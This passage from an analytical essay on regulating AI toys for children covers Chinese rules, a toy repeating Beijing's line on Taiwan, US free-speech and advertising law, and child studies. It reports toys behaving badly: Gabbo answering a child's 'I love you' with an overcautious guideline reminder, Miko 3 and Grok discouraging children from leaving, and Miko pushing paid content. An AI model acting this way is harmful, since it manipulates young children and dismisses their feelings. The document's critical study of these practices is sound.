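The Chinese government gives broad reasons for its 2026 rules. According to Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an official of the Cyberspace Administration said that the rules aim to promote sound development, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect citizens' rights. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) names emotional dependence as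 a growing risk, though the rules also encourage companies to expand into care for children. *The double-edged sword of smart toys in China* (Ji, 2026), published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 per cent preferred to rely on AI and avoid thinking for themselves, and another 20 per cent tended to talk only to AI.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, the Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan (2026) defends the general approach. She argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool and lets users decide how close to get to it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese law, she says, recognises that users are vulnerable and builds values into the product to protect them. Her argument is strong when the user is four, because a child that young shouldn't be left to decide how close to get to a toy. It supports the rules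 on consent, virtual relatives and goodbyes, but not the answer about Xi, since a toy that defends a head of state does not make a child any safer from dependence. Only national security could justify that answer, and an eight-year-old's remark to a toy cat poses very little threat to it.

### Why Miiloo said it in America

Neither set of Chinese rules seems to require Miiloo to recite Beijing's position to American children. The 2023 measures cover services for the public in mainland China, and the final 2026 rules cover services for the public within China. The draft of the 2026 rules did not cover products aimed at users overseas, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

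The language model is a more likely explanation. Spichak reports that Miiloo runs on DeepSeek, a model whose developer must follow Chinese rules. If Miriat put the same model into toys for export, American children would hear answers meant to satisfy Chinese regulators. Kamieński suspects a more deliberate effort and describes DeepSeek as coded to promote China's soft power. NBC's test can't show which explanation is right, because Miiloo would give the same answer about Taiwan whether the cause was a propaganda campaign or a careless choice of supplier. Miriat probably had alternatives, since Xinhua reports that makers can fit toys like the panda with different models for different markets.

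### What an American government may forbid

If a state legislature responded by banning toys from telling children that Taiwan is part of China, the law would almost certainly fail in court. The First Amendment restrains American governments from restricting speech, and judges are most hostile to viewpoint discrimination, which means penalising one opinion on a subject while allowing its opposite. A ban on all talk of Taiwan would treat both sides alike but still single out speech by its subject. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such a rule, a test that few laws survive. The government has to prove that it has a compelling purpose and that no milder rule would achieve it.

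The legislature also could not make toys give the opposite answer. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag, and the same principle protects companies from having to recite a government's opinions. The official American position may also differ from what the legislators expect, because the United States does not formally recognise Taiwan as a country.

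The leading case on children is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down, by seven votes to two, a California law banning the sale of violent video games to anyone under 18. Justice Scalia wrote that games communicate ideas just as books do, and that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". California's evidence linked violent games to aggression but did not show that they caused it, and the measured effects were small and hard to distinguish from those of cartoons. The state also argued that the law helped parents. Scalia replied that not all parents cared whether their children bought the games, so the law partly enforced what the state thought parents ought to want.

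A state that banned political doctrine from toys would have even less evidence than California had in *Brown*, because the experiments on trust did not test political beliefs. Two of the other opinions in *Brown* give regulators some support. Justice Alito agreed with the result but warned against assuming that new interactive technology affects children as books do. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that the founding generation recognised no right to speak to children without going through their parents. If the Court adopted his view, it would probably uphold a ban on toys that teach children political doctrine without their parents' consent.

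The Supreme Court has given states more room to restrict sexual material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, because a state may keep minors from seeing material that is obscene for them. That decision could support a rule against sexual talk by toys, but not a rule on what toys say about Taiwan.

### Whether a toy's answers are speech

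People wrote the video games in *Brown*, but American courts have not settled whether sentences composed by a language model count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind an app of AI characters after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company compared its chatbot's output to music and games, according to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case on free-speech grounds. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". But she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive it, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*.

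Both sides argued over an earlier case in which the owners of a talking cat called Blackie had raised his right to free speech, and the court had joked that Blackie could speak for himself. The mother's lawyers used the case to argue that speech needs a person who means to say something, while the company called the comparison misplaced, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

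Free-speech advocates disliked Conway's ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls her doubt unfortunate. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the decision as a "punt", which seems fair, since she postponed the question. The parties have reportedly settled, so no appeals court will review her ruling.

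A toy's speech is easier to attribute to a person than a general chatbot's, because someone at the toy company writes the toy's system prompt. If the prompt tells a toy bear to teach that God loves every child, someone chose that message. It's harder to identify a speaker if the bear says the same thing only because its training made the words likely. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Barrett raised a similar question about social media companies that leave their decisions to AI. A company that deliberately teaches religion through a toy may therefore have more constitutional protection than one whose toy does so only as a result of its training.

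If judges decided that these toys' answers are not speech, a state would face far fewer constitutional obstacles to banning Miiloo's answer about Taiwan, but also to ordering every toy to praise the governor.

### Opinions, labels and off switches

A regulator who wants a rule to last should therefore say as little as possible about a toy's opinions.

| Rule | What it regulates | Chance of surviving in court |
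|---|---|---|
| No toy may say that Taiwan is part of China | One opinion | Almost none |
| No toy may talk about politics | A subject | Poor |
| The seller must name the model and whoever wrote its instructions | Disclosure | Good, if limited to facts |
| The toy must stop when asked, and parents must be able to see transcripts | Product design | Best |

Design rules are the most likely to survive a legal challenge because they apply whatever the toy says. Singer and Sheehan point out that China and California take very different approaches to AI, but both require chatbots to remind users to take a break, after two hours in China and three in California. But a legislature can't help a rule about opinions survive by calling it a design rule. A requirement that toys be designed not to express political views, for example, is still a restriction on political views.

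Disclosure rules are a little riskier. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has generally let governments make sellers state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. In 2024 an appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses report how their services might expose children to harmful content, because the requirement made companies give opinions. A rule for toys can require the company to disclose who wrote the instructions, but it shouldn't require the company to judge whether they are good for children.

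The safest rules unfortunately do the least about doctrine. Miiloo could have an excellent off switch and still give the same answer about Taiwan.

### Is Beijing's doctrine different from a company's?

American law draws less of a distinction than many Americans would between a foreign government's doctrine and the unexamined opinions of a company in California. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court held that Americans were entitled to receive it without asking. In 2025 the Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, but it relied on China's possible access to users' data, not on the politics of the videos.

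Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, was also worried about data. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), he asked the Education Department to warn schools about BubblePal, a DeepSeek-based gadget that makes a stuffed toy talk. He was concerned that Chinese authorities could demand children's conversations from the company, and he did not mention what the gadget might teach. A government that wants to act against such toys has a stronger legal basis for regulating how they handle data than for regulating what they teach.

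A child would notice little difference between the two kinds of lesson, because she hears both in the same friendly voice and nobody announces either. The domestic kind, such as the philosophy of belief in Grok's answers, may well reach more children, because four-year-olds are surely more likely to ask about God than about Taiwan.

State doctrine, whether Chinese or American, differs in kind from a toy maker's unstated values, mainly because of who can change the answer. If parents complain about Grok, Curio can rewrite its system prompt the same day, and a competitor can sell a toy that answers differently. A company in China can't offer families there a toy that calls Xi a dictator, even if many of them would buy it. The Chinese government also regulates how toys describe its claim to Taiwan, a dispute to which it is a party, whereas Curio gains nothing if a child decides that faith is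 personal.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order applies only to federal purchases, but a supplier that adjusted a model to keep federal contracts might sell the same model to a toy company.

Makers can avoid much of the problem by treating Taiwan like any other disputed question. If a child brings it up, the toy can say, "Taiwan has its own government. China says Taiwan belongs to China, and lots of people in Taiwan disagree." An American legislature probably can't require that answer, but a retailer can refuse to stock toys that don't give it.

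### Saying who set the values

Parents could at least know whose values a toy reflects. Emily Goodacre, one of the Cambridge researchers who watched children play with Gabbo, wants packages to carry something like a nutrition label that covers the toy's training data, guardrails and underlying model, Spichak reports. The training data would be the least useful part, since no parent can infer what a toy will say about Taiwan from a description of billions of web pages. A more useful label for Miiloo might read: "Language model: DeepSeek, China. Chinese law requires AI services for the public there to uphold core socialist values. Instructions written by: Miriat." An American toy should carry the same information, and if its maker has not chosen how it answers questions about God, the label should say so, even if that is embarrassing.

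The wording on a toy's box should stay neutral. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that classed some foreign films as "political propaganda" and made distributors disclose the films' origin. The films in question were Canadian and dealt with nuclear war and acid rain. The Court allowed the term because people could still show the films, but on a toy box it would frighten parents without telling them what the toy says. Published sample answers from the toy would tell them much more, and would let a parent who agrees with Beijing about Taiwan buy the toy for that reason.

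Labels will often be wrong or out of date, so the maker should keep the current details in the parents' app, tell parents before changing supplier, and give regulators enough records to check those details. Under China's 2023 measures, inspectors can already require a company to explain where its training data came from and what rules its staff used to label the data.

A label also doesn't help the child, who can't read it. Kamieński notes that FoloToy offers to customise its toys with parents' voices, and he finds the prospect of propaganda in a parent's voice especially unsettling. Attributing a belief to the family no longer protects the child if the toy uses her mother's voice to say something her mother has never heard. A maker that offers parents' voices should use them only for words the parents have approved, such as a bedtime story.

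## What a toy may sell or promote

American governments have little power over a toy's opinions but much more over its sales pitches. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a government may ban misleading advertising. It may also restrict truthful advertising if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. A law against Miiloo's answer about Taiwan would have to pass a much stricter test. Regulators have argued about advertising to children for half a century, so anyone writing a rule for AI toys can see which earlier rules lasted.

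### When children notice that someone is selling

To deal with an advertisement, a child has to recognize it as one and then understand that its maker is trying to make her want something. Children learn these two skills several years apart, according to a research review for the American Psychological Association, *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* (Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues, 2004).

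Before about age four or five, children don't consistently tell commercials from programmes, and they often describe a commercial as if it were a scene in the show. Those who can tell the difference go by surface features, such as commercials being shorter or funnier. Announcements like "We'll be right back after these messages" generally don't help, probably because they look and sound like the rest of the show and often feature its characters.

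Most children don't recognise persuasive intent, the aim of getting them to want or buy something, until they are seven or eight. In a role-playing experiment with *Sesame Street* characters, preschoolers understood buying much earlier than selling. In another study, six-year-olds could not describe themselves favourably to improve their chances of getting onto a team. A child who doesn't yet understand self-promotion is unlikely to recognise it in an advertiser. Children who watched a lot of television understood commercials no better than others of the same age, so a year of hearing sales pitches from a toy probably won't teach a four-year-old to recognise their purpose.

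Some researchers suspected that young children understood more than they could put into words. In 1980 a team showed a commercial to children aged three to six and let them answer with pictures. When asked what the commercial was meant to get them to do, about 80 per cent chose a picture of a mother and child buying cereal rather than one of a child watching television. Several other researchers tried to repeat this result and failed. Even if they had succeeded, the result would show only that children knew the commercial was about buying cereal, not that they knew the advertiser may exaggerate how good the cereal is.

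The Advertising Association, the British advertising industry's trade body, reports similar ages. Its *Children and commercial communications* (2014) describes a study in which none of the six-year-olds, a quarter of the eight-year-olds and a third of the ten-year-olds talked about advertisements in terms of persuasion. The association has no obvious reason to understate how well children understand advertising.

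Critics have attacked fixed age limits on advertising from opposite directions. ChangeLab Solutions' *Implicit persuasion in interactive marketing* argues that there is no "magic age" at which advertising becomes fair, because some of it works without the viewer noticing. A ten-year-old who understands persuasion is still unprotected from advertising she doesn't notice. *The Effects of Food Marketing on Children's Preferences*, by contrast, questions the usual claim that children under eight are easier to persuade because they don't understand what commercials are for. Both criticisms matter a great deal when choosing between an age limit of eight and one of thirteen, but they matter less for toys sold to children aged three to seven, nearly all of whom are too young for anyone to expect them to understand a pitch.

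Advertisements work on young children. Wilcox and colleagues found that a single commercial can change which brand a child prefers, and that a child may still like the product a week later, after forgetting the commercial. A parent who asks a child what a talking toy said about breakfast cereal may therefore learn nothing useful. However, nearly all of this research concerned television, and in 2004 the reviewers knew "virtually nothing" about interactive advertising. Applying the research to talking toys is an extrapolation, but it seems unlikely that a pitch would be easier to recognise when it comes from a child's favourite toy.

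### A ban that failed in Washington and survived in Quebec

If young children can't recognise persuasion, the simplest rule is to ban advertising to them. The FTC proposed this for television in 1978. Tracy Westen, who was in charge of the proceeding, describes the plan in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006). It would have banned all television advertising to children too young to understand that commercials are meant to sell. For children of roughly eight to eleven, it would have banned commercials for highly sugared products that damage teeth.

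Broadcasters, advertisers, and food and toy companies fought the rule through Congress. Business groups concentrated on the bill that renewed the FTC's authorisation every three years, which Riegel's *The FTC in the 1980's* (1981) calls the agency's "Achilles' heel". Congress then passed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980, which barred the FTC from basing this rule, or any substantially similar one, on the claim that advertising to children is unfair. The FTC closed the proceeding the following year.

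People still disagree about why the proposal failed. *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004), the much-cited account by a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, is usually read as a warning about agency overreach. The legal scholar Luke Herrine disputes this standard story in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of FTC Unfairness Authority Conference Call with Luke Herrine*. Riegel's article partly supports Herrine's doubts, because it shows that Congress also cut the FTC's authority over funeral homes, insurance and trademarks, which were unrelated to children's advertising.

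FTC staff concluded in 1981 that very young children could not understand or discount commercials, but that a ban on advertising to them would be unworkable because they watched the same programmes as everyone else. A ban on advertising by talking toys sold for "ages 3+" would mostly avoid this problem, because such a toy usually talks to one child at a time and often has an app that asks for the child's age.

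Quebec has had such a ban since 1980. Its Consumer Protection Act prohibits commercial advertising directed at children under 13. To decide whether an advertisement is directed at children, officials consider the product, how the advertisement presents it, and when and where the advertisement appears. Irwin Toy, a Canadian toy company, challenged the ban, and in 1989 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it by three votes to two. The majority agreed that advertising is protected expression but relied on the FTC staff's findings about young children to justify the restriction. The evidence was strongest for children under six, but the majority let Quebec draw the line at 13 because a legislature may make a reasonable choice where the science is uncertain. The dissenters thought Quebec had not shown enough harm to justify the ban.

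Sweden also bans television advertising to children under 12. The Advertising Association attributes the ban partly to research by Bjurström, who concluded that most children fully understand the purpose of advertising only around or after that age. But in 1997 the European Court of Justice held that Sweden could not apply the ban to programmes broadcast from other member states, so advertisers could avoid it by broadcasting from London. A rule for AI toys should therefore apply to whatever a company sells in a country, wherever the server is.

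An American state that copied Quebec's ban on advertising to children would have to satisfy the *Central Hudson* test for restrictions on commercial speech. In *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts' limits on outdoor tobacco advertising near schools and playgrounds, largely because they kept too much advertising from adults. A state could avoid that problem by regulating only what the toy says to the child and leaving the company free to send offers to the child's parents.

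### Why a cartoon hero can't sell his own doll

American television regulators took a narrower approach than the FTC, allowing advertising to children but limiting how much stations could show and who could deliver it.

The FCC's rules on advertising to children began with a children's programme about Hot Wheels cars, produced by the cars' maker around 1970. The FCC ruled against programmes designed mainly to sell a sponsor's product, Education Week reported in 1983. It later urged stations to limit advertising time and to separate commercials clearly from programmes. It also discouraged host selling, in which a programme's own character advertises to the children watching it. According to *Children's Television Act of 1990*, the FCC believed that children were "far more trusting of and vulnerable to commercial 'pitches' than are adults".

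In 1984 the FCC repealed several of its television advertising policies and left the amount of advertising to the market. Toy companies were already producing cartoons about He-Man, Strawberry Shortcake and G.I. Joe. In 1987 an appeals court told the agency to explain its decision. The commissioners then voted unanimously to review whether children's programmes needed advertising limits and whether toy-based shows were really commercials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Will Review Kidvid Ad Policy*.

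In 1990, Congress limited commercials in children's television programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. The limits still apply to programmes for children aged 12 and under.

It was harder to decide when a whole programme is an advertisement. Campaigners wanted to count shows such as *G.I. Joe*, which they said existed mainly to sell toys. *New Federal Rules for Children's Television Draw Fire* (Walsh, 1990) reports that some people in the industry wondered whether such a strict definition would also cover *Sesame Street*, which had a very successful line of toys. The FCC avoided the problem by counting a show as a "program-length commercial" only if a commercial for an associated product ran during it. Peggy Charren, who led Action for Children's Television, called this "outrageous" because it was already illegal to advertise G.I. Joe toys during the *G.I.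 Joe* show.

The penalty under this definition is unusually severe. If a station shows one 30-second commercial for a doll during a half-hour cartoon about her, the entire half-hour counts as advertising, which puts the station over its limit. The University of Oregon's *Program-Length Commercials* notes that the station must also leave at least 60 seconds of unrelated material between the cartoon and the commercial. The FCC even gives the example of a cereal commercial that promotes a free toy from the show.

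In 2018, stations owned by Sinclair and other companies advertised the Hot Wheels Super Ultimate Garage during a programme called *Team Hot Wheels*. In 2024 the FCC fined the owners of more than 100 stations a total of $3,334,000, according to the law firm Wiley's *Children's Programming Commercial Limits Violations Result in $3M Fine for Broadcasters* (2024). Sinclair blamed a miscommunication, but the FCC replied that a station is responsible for what it airs even if another company supplied the programme and the commercial. A toy company should likewise be responsible for a sales pitch its toy makes, even if another company supplied the language model.

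Two of the five commissioners had dissented from the fine, partly because of recent Supreme Court decisions that limit agencies' powers. Communications Daily (2025) reported that Sinclair later settled its $2.6 million share for $500,000. The host-selling rule survived, probably because it is easy to check by watching the tape to see whether the car in the commercial is the car in the show.

These rules apply only to television companies. Wiley's account begins with a lawyer whose children love a chocolate bar that a YouTube star promotes in his own videos, which would bring a fine on broadcast television. The rules don't prevent an AI toy from promoting products in the same way.

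### Orders to buy, and an industry's own code

A 2005 European Union directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits advertisements that directly urge children to buy something, or to persuade their parents or other adults to buy it for them. The ban applies in any medium, so it already covers advertisements spoken by a toy, and a regulator doesn't have to prove that a child was misled.

In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ban to the online game *Runes of Magic*. In an advertisement, the company had invited players to grab a good opportunity and give their armour and weapons that certain something. The products and prices appeared only on a linked page, but the court treated the advertisement and the page as a single sales pitch. It took the informal "du" and the youthful slang as evidence that the company was addressing children.

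The European ban has lasted because it restricts advertisers very little. A company may show children a toy for hours as long as it doesn't tell them to buy it. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU. *ASA publishes new guidance on in-game purchases*, from the law firm Harbottle & Lewis, warns that countdown timers and hints that paying leads to success can also put unfair pressure on players. *Guidance on advertising in-game purchases*, from Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, applies the advertising code to prompts inside a game when they concern real money, so a company can't escape the code by saying that its prompt is part of the game.

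In the United States, the most detailed rules come from the industry. The Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), run by the non-profit BBB National Programs, has a code for advertising to children under 13. In 2024, CARU warned companies, including toy manufacturers, that the code also applies when they use AI (BBB National Programs, 2024). *Generative AI & Kids* (BBB National Programs, 2025) listed hidden marketing and pressure on children to buy things among the risks of AI products, and advised companies to disclose advertising clearly and disable nudges. The working group that produced it included employees of Hasbro and Nickelodeon.

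The code covers the tactics a friendly toy could use most easily. BBB National Programs' *Selling to Kids Online?* tells advertisers not to say "Buy it now", call a price "only" so much, or hint that a loving parent would buy the product or that it will make a child popular. The organization's *In-App Ads and Purchases* adds that companies shouldn't make an ad look like part of a game.

CARU asks companies to cooperate. It can't fine those that refuse, but it can refer them to the FTC or a state attorney general. This works well with a company that has a reputation to protect. Marketing Dive reports that Mattel quickly fixed unlabelled video advertisements in its app *Barbie Sparkle Blast* after CARU objected to them. Children had been watching the videos to earn virtual coins for their Barbie's outfits.

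Self-regulation works less well when CARU has to reconsider its own approval. Truth in Advertising (2023), a consumer group, complained about Walmart's branded world inside the game platform Roblox, and CARU declined to act because it had already found that the game complied. An obscure vendor selling toy bears through an online marketplace also has much less to fear from bad publicity than Mattel does. The code is a good basis for a law but does not adequately replace one.

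### Host, programme and advertisement in one voice

The television rules depend on someone being able to separate the programme, the character and the commercial. An AI toy is the character, its conversation is the programme, and any recommendation it makes is the commercial, with nothing to mark the change from one to another.

A sales pitch from a conversational toy is harder to notice than one on television. Four- and five-year-olds recognise a commercial because it is shorter or funnier than the show, but a toy bear can sell a story pack in the same voice it used to discuss whales, and in a sentence of the same length. A child who has learned to recognise television commercials may therefore fail to recognise the bear's pitch. The bear can also wait until she is enjoying a story before making the pitch, and ask her why if she says no. The company may know from past conversations what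 she wants most.

Limits on advertising time would be useless for toys. If a pitch takes four seconds, a talking bear could deliver 157 of them in an hour and stay within the weekend limit of 10.5 minutes per hour. The ban on host selling fits much better because it restricts who may advertise. A toy is always the host, so the ban would prevent it from selling anything.

A television rule about websites offers a model for what the company may do instead. The FCC's *Children's Educational Television* explains that a children's programme may show a web address only if the page it leads to isn't used for selling or advertising, and may not show it at all if the site uses one of the programme's characters to sell products. A toy that sends a child to its maker's shop would break a rule like this even if it never mentioned a price.

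### Miko's fourth suggestion

A toy can make a paid offer part of a conversation, as the Miko 3 robot did. After each exchange, the robot displayed four questions or activities on its screen for the child to choose from. In 2025, Murray and colleagues found that the fourth option sometimes opened content that required a Miko Max subscription, which costs $14.99 a month or $99 a year. These suggestions included "Please open Disney Stories" and "Please open Barbie Vlogger", and they appeared whether or not the family subscribed.

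Murray and colleagues thought a child who kept encountering locked content might become frustrated and ask a parent to pay. Their testers were adults, so they didn't see this happen, but it is a reasonable prediction. Wilcox and colleagues found that parents and children commonly have conflicts when a parent refuses something the child saw advertised.

Miko's subscription bundles entertainment with parental supervision, so a parent who wants better controls has to buy the entertainment too. The Gadgeteer, a product review site, found that owners who didn't subscribe got limited progress reports, parental controls, and Disney, Paramount and Mattel content. Miko also gives children "gems" for every day they play, which they can exchange for stickers. Collecting gems brings children back to the screen where the offers appear, even though it isn't itself a purchase.

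Miko's fourth suggestion, "Please open Disney Stories," is a problem because it is worded as the child's request to the robot, doesn't mention money, and sits beside three ordinary suggestions. Miko could use the same features to argue that it isn't an advertisement. CARU's compliance manager, Gonnella, gives the example of a glittering treasure chest in a children's game that plays an advertisement when the child clicks on it. The game probably breaks the code unless it makes clear that the chest leads to an advertisement. Miko's suggestion is similar to the chest, though plainer.

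Quebec would probably treat the suggestion as advertising directed at children because of the product, the wording and where it appears. The European ban is less certain to apply because the robot doesn't tell the child to buy anything, but the company could still be at risk because the German court was willing to treat a link and the page behind it as one pitch. The FCC's rules don't cover robots, but if Miko were a television character, offering a paid Disney story during its own show would be host selling.

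Miko could fix this by showing paid content only to families that already subscribe. Everyone else would see four suggestions that work. The company could still advertise the subscription in the parents' app, where the person who pays would see it.

### Six sentences from a toy bear

The hypothetical bear Bramble has a plush friend called Fox, which the company sells separately, and a shop full of story packs. The table applies four sets of rules to six things Bramble might say. The television column treats him as a character in a children's programme. No court or regulator has ruled on these sentences, so the answers are predictions.

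| What Bramble says | US television rules | Quebec | EU exhortation ban | CARU's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm Bramble Bear!" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Fox lives in my forest too." | Allowed | Doubtful | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| "Star Pops are the best breakfast." (A cereal company paid for this.) | Banned | Banned | Not covered | Banned unless disclosed |
| "That story is in a pack. A grown-up has to choose it." (The child asked for the story.) | Probably banned | Doubtful | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
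| "Hurry! The snow story goes away tonight." | Banned | Banned | Probably banned | Banned |
| "Ask Mum for the new story pack!" | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The FTC's 1978 proposal covered only television, but applying its principle to toys would shorten the table. Under that principle, any advertising to a child too young to understand selling is unfair, however it is worded.

A company could pay for a toy to say "Star Pops are the best breakfast" without breaking the European ban on exhorting children to buy, because the sentence doesn't tell the child to do anything. Other European rules on hidden advertising may apply. CARU relies on disclosure, which doesn't help much at this age. Wilcox and colleagues describe research in which fewer than one in four children from kindergarten to second grade understood "some assembly required", while more than twice as many understood "you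 have to put it together". Simpler words can explain a fact about a toy, but "a cereal company paid me to say this" only warns children who already know why a company would pay.

All four sets of rules prohibit "Ask Mum for the new story pack!", although it sounds very like "Get a parent's permission before ordering", which CARU's code recommends for products that children can order themselves. BBB National Programs' *How to Recognize Advertising to Children* treats "Ask your parents" as a sign that an advertisement is aimed at children. An adult can distinguish asking for permission from asking for a present, but to a four-year-old both mean going to find Mum and talking about the story pack.

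This similarity makes the fourth sentence the hardest to judge. The child asked for the story, and Bramble's answer is true and leaves the decision to an adult. But she also learns from it that the story exists and that an adult can get it for her. A better reply would be "I don't have that story. Shall we do the one about the swing?" This is just as true, and her parents can find out about the pack through the app.

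The same problem arises when a family reaches a toy's monthly limit on free use. If a toy bear stops in the middle of a story and says that it needs more talking time, its request works as a very effective advertisement. The company should warn the parents in advance and let the bear finish the story. A company can legitimately charge a subscription because talking toys cost money to run every month, but it has no good reason to make the toy ask for the money.

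### Every branded toy already advertises itself

A toy maker may object that a Barbie doll has always advertised Barbie. The box shows other dolls, which are sold separately, and no one thinks parents need protection from the doll. On this view, a rule against commercial speech by toys singles out a new product for doing what toys have done for decades.

Television regulators partly accepted this argument. Charren distinguished *Sesame Street*, which licensed its characters after the show began, from cartoons that toy companies had built around toys they already sold. The FCC didn't adopt her distinction. Walsh reported in 1991 that its final rule kept G.I. Joe commercials out of the *G.I. Joe* cartoon but didn't restrict the cartoon itself. Next TV's *FCC Seeks Comment on 'Zevo-3' Challenge* describes a later dispute over the same argument, about a cartoon whose heroes the shoe company Skechers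 had first created for its advertisements. The Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, now called Fairplay, said that the whole show was a commercial, which the channel, Nicktoons, denied.

Charren's distinction makes more sense as criticism than as law, because it depends on why someone created a character. The distinction would also be pointless for toys, since nearly all of them are made to be sold. A parent who buys a Bramble bear knows the child will hear the name Bramble, so a rule against a toy saying its own name would protect nobody.

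A rule should allow a talking toy to have a brand but forbid it to offer, recommend or request anything that costs money. A silent doll can also make a child want another doll, but it can't bring up the subject at bedtime, answer her doubts or tell her to ask her mother for one. A parent who buys a talking toy hasn't agreed to let it sell things to the child.

Fox is harder to classify, because a story about a bear needs other characters and the company will naturally sell the popular ones. Reading the system prompt can help an inspector decide, because it shows what the company asked for. "Bramble's best friend is Fox" is part of a story, but "Mention Fox at least once in every conversation, and say how much fun it would be if he visited" is marketing. A company could leave that instruction out of the prompt and train the model to do the same thing, so the inspector would also need to count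 how often Fox comes up in test conversations.

A toy can promote a product even when nobody has planned or paid for the promotion. Murray and colleagues found that Miko 3 sometimes misheard its name as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game meant for players of 17 and over. The robot then talked about the game, and once asked a tester whether they enjoyed playing it. Advertising rules don't cover this, because there is no advertiser. But a child can't tell a paid recommendation from an accidental one, so the maker should instruct the toy not to bring up brands or recommend them. If a child asks what to have for breakfast, Bramble can say "cereal" without naming a brand.

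## What a toy may say about itself and about friendship

Even a toy that never mentions a brand can tell a child that it loves her, missed her or is her best friend. Children of three or four are only beginning to learn what a friend is, and they learn partly from a toy that says these things every day.

### Fourteen children and a toy called Gabbo

In March 2026 Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, of the University of Cambridge, published *AI in the Early Years*, the first close study of how such young children play with these toys. Over a year they surveyed people who work with young children, held focus groups and workshops with them and with 19 leaders of children's charities, and filmed 14 children playing with Curio's soft toy Gabbo at children's centres in London. After the play, they interviewed each child and a parent, using drawing to help them talk. The children were three to five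 years old, according to Sim, in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns*. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* explains that the researchers concentrated on poorer areas and kept the group small to watch the play in detail.

The children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek. When a five-year-old told it "I love you," Gabbo replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided," and asked how she would like to proceed. Gibson suggested in Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* that the guardrails were overcompensating. A five-year-old doesn't know what a guideline is and may well conclude she has done something wrong.

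When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy Gabbo replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." Gabbo had misheard him as saying "you're sad", Dezeen reports, so its reply made sense as a correction. The boy couldn't know that, and the researchers think he may have learned that his sadness was unimportant. When another three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, it said "I can't open the present" and changed the subject, whereas an ordinary teddy bear would have let the child keep pretending.

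Gabbo also ignored interruptions, mistook parents' voices for the child's and worked poorly when several people played together. Several children became visibly frustrated because it didn't seem to be listening.

The evidence of benefits is weaker than some summaries suggest. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), from the Cambridge AI centre that Gibson co-directs, reports as a finding that such toys could support language development. But this was mainly what parents and educators expected, and some educators thought it would happen only eventually. A few filmed play sessions can't show whether a child's vocabulary has grown. The experiments with Elinor and the talking picture book are much better evidence on that point, though they tested a different kind of product. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a paper on the views of people in the early years sector, reports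 that they could imagine a role for these toys in language development but thought friendship inappropriate.

The study is also weak evidence that children form unusual attachments to AI toys. Children kiss ordinary teddy bears too, and Goodacre said the affection might just reflect a vivid imagination. She was more worried that children might tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult. If the toy then misunderstands, as Gabbo did, the child gets no comfort from the toy or an adult.

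The researchers recommended clearer labels and privacy policies, and asked makers to test toys with children and consult child-protection specialists before selling them. They advised parents to keep the toys in shared rooms and join in the play. The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide* adds that they want model suppliers to serve only companies that can demonstrate ethical design, and regulators to limit how far a toy may affirm friendship with a young child. The last of these proposals most directly affects what a toy may say.

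### How toys say goodbye

In their 2025 tests for PIRG, Murray and colleagues told three toys they were leaving. Kumma said that was fine and that it would be there whenever they wanted to talk. Curio's Grok sometimes said "Catch you later, space explorer", but at other times said "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together instead.

Miko 3 did the most to discourage testers from leaving. When one asked "Can I go now?", the robot looked frightened, covered its face with its hands and rocked back and forth, then suggested that the tester ask it to make a square. When another tester said he wanted to play with his friends, Miko 3 started a nursery-rhyme video.

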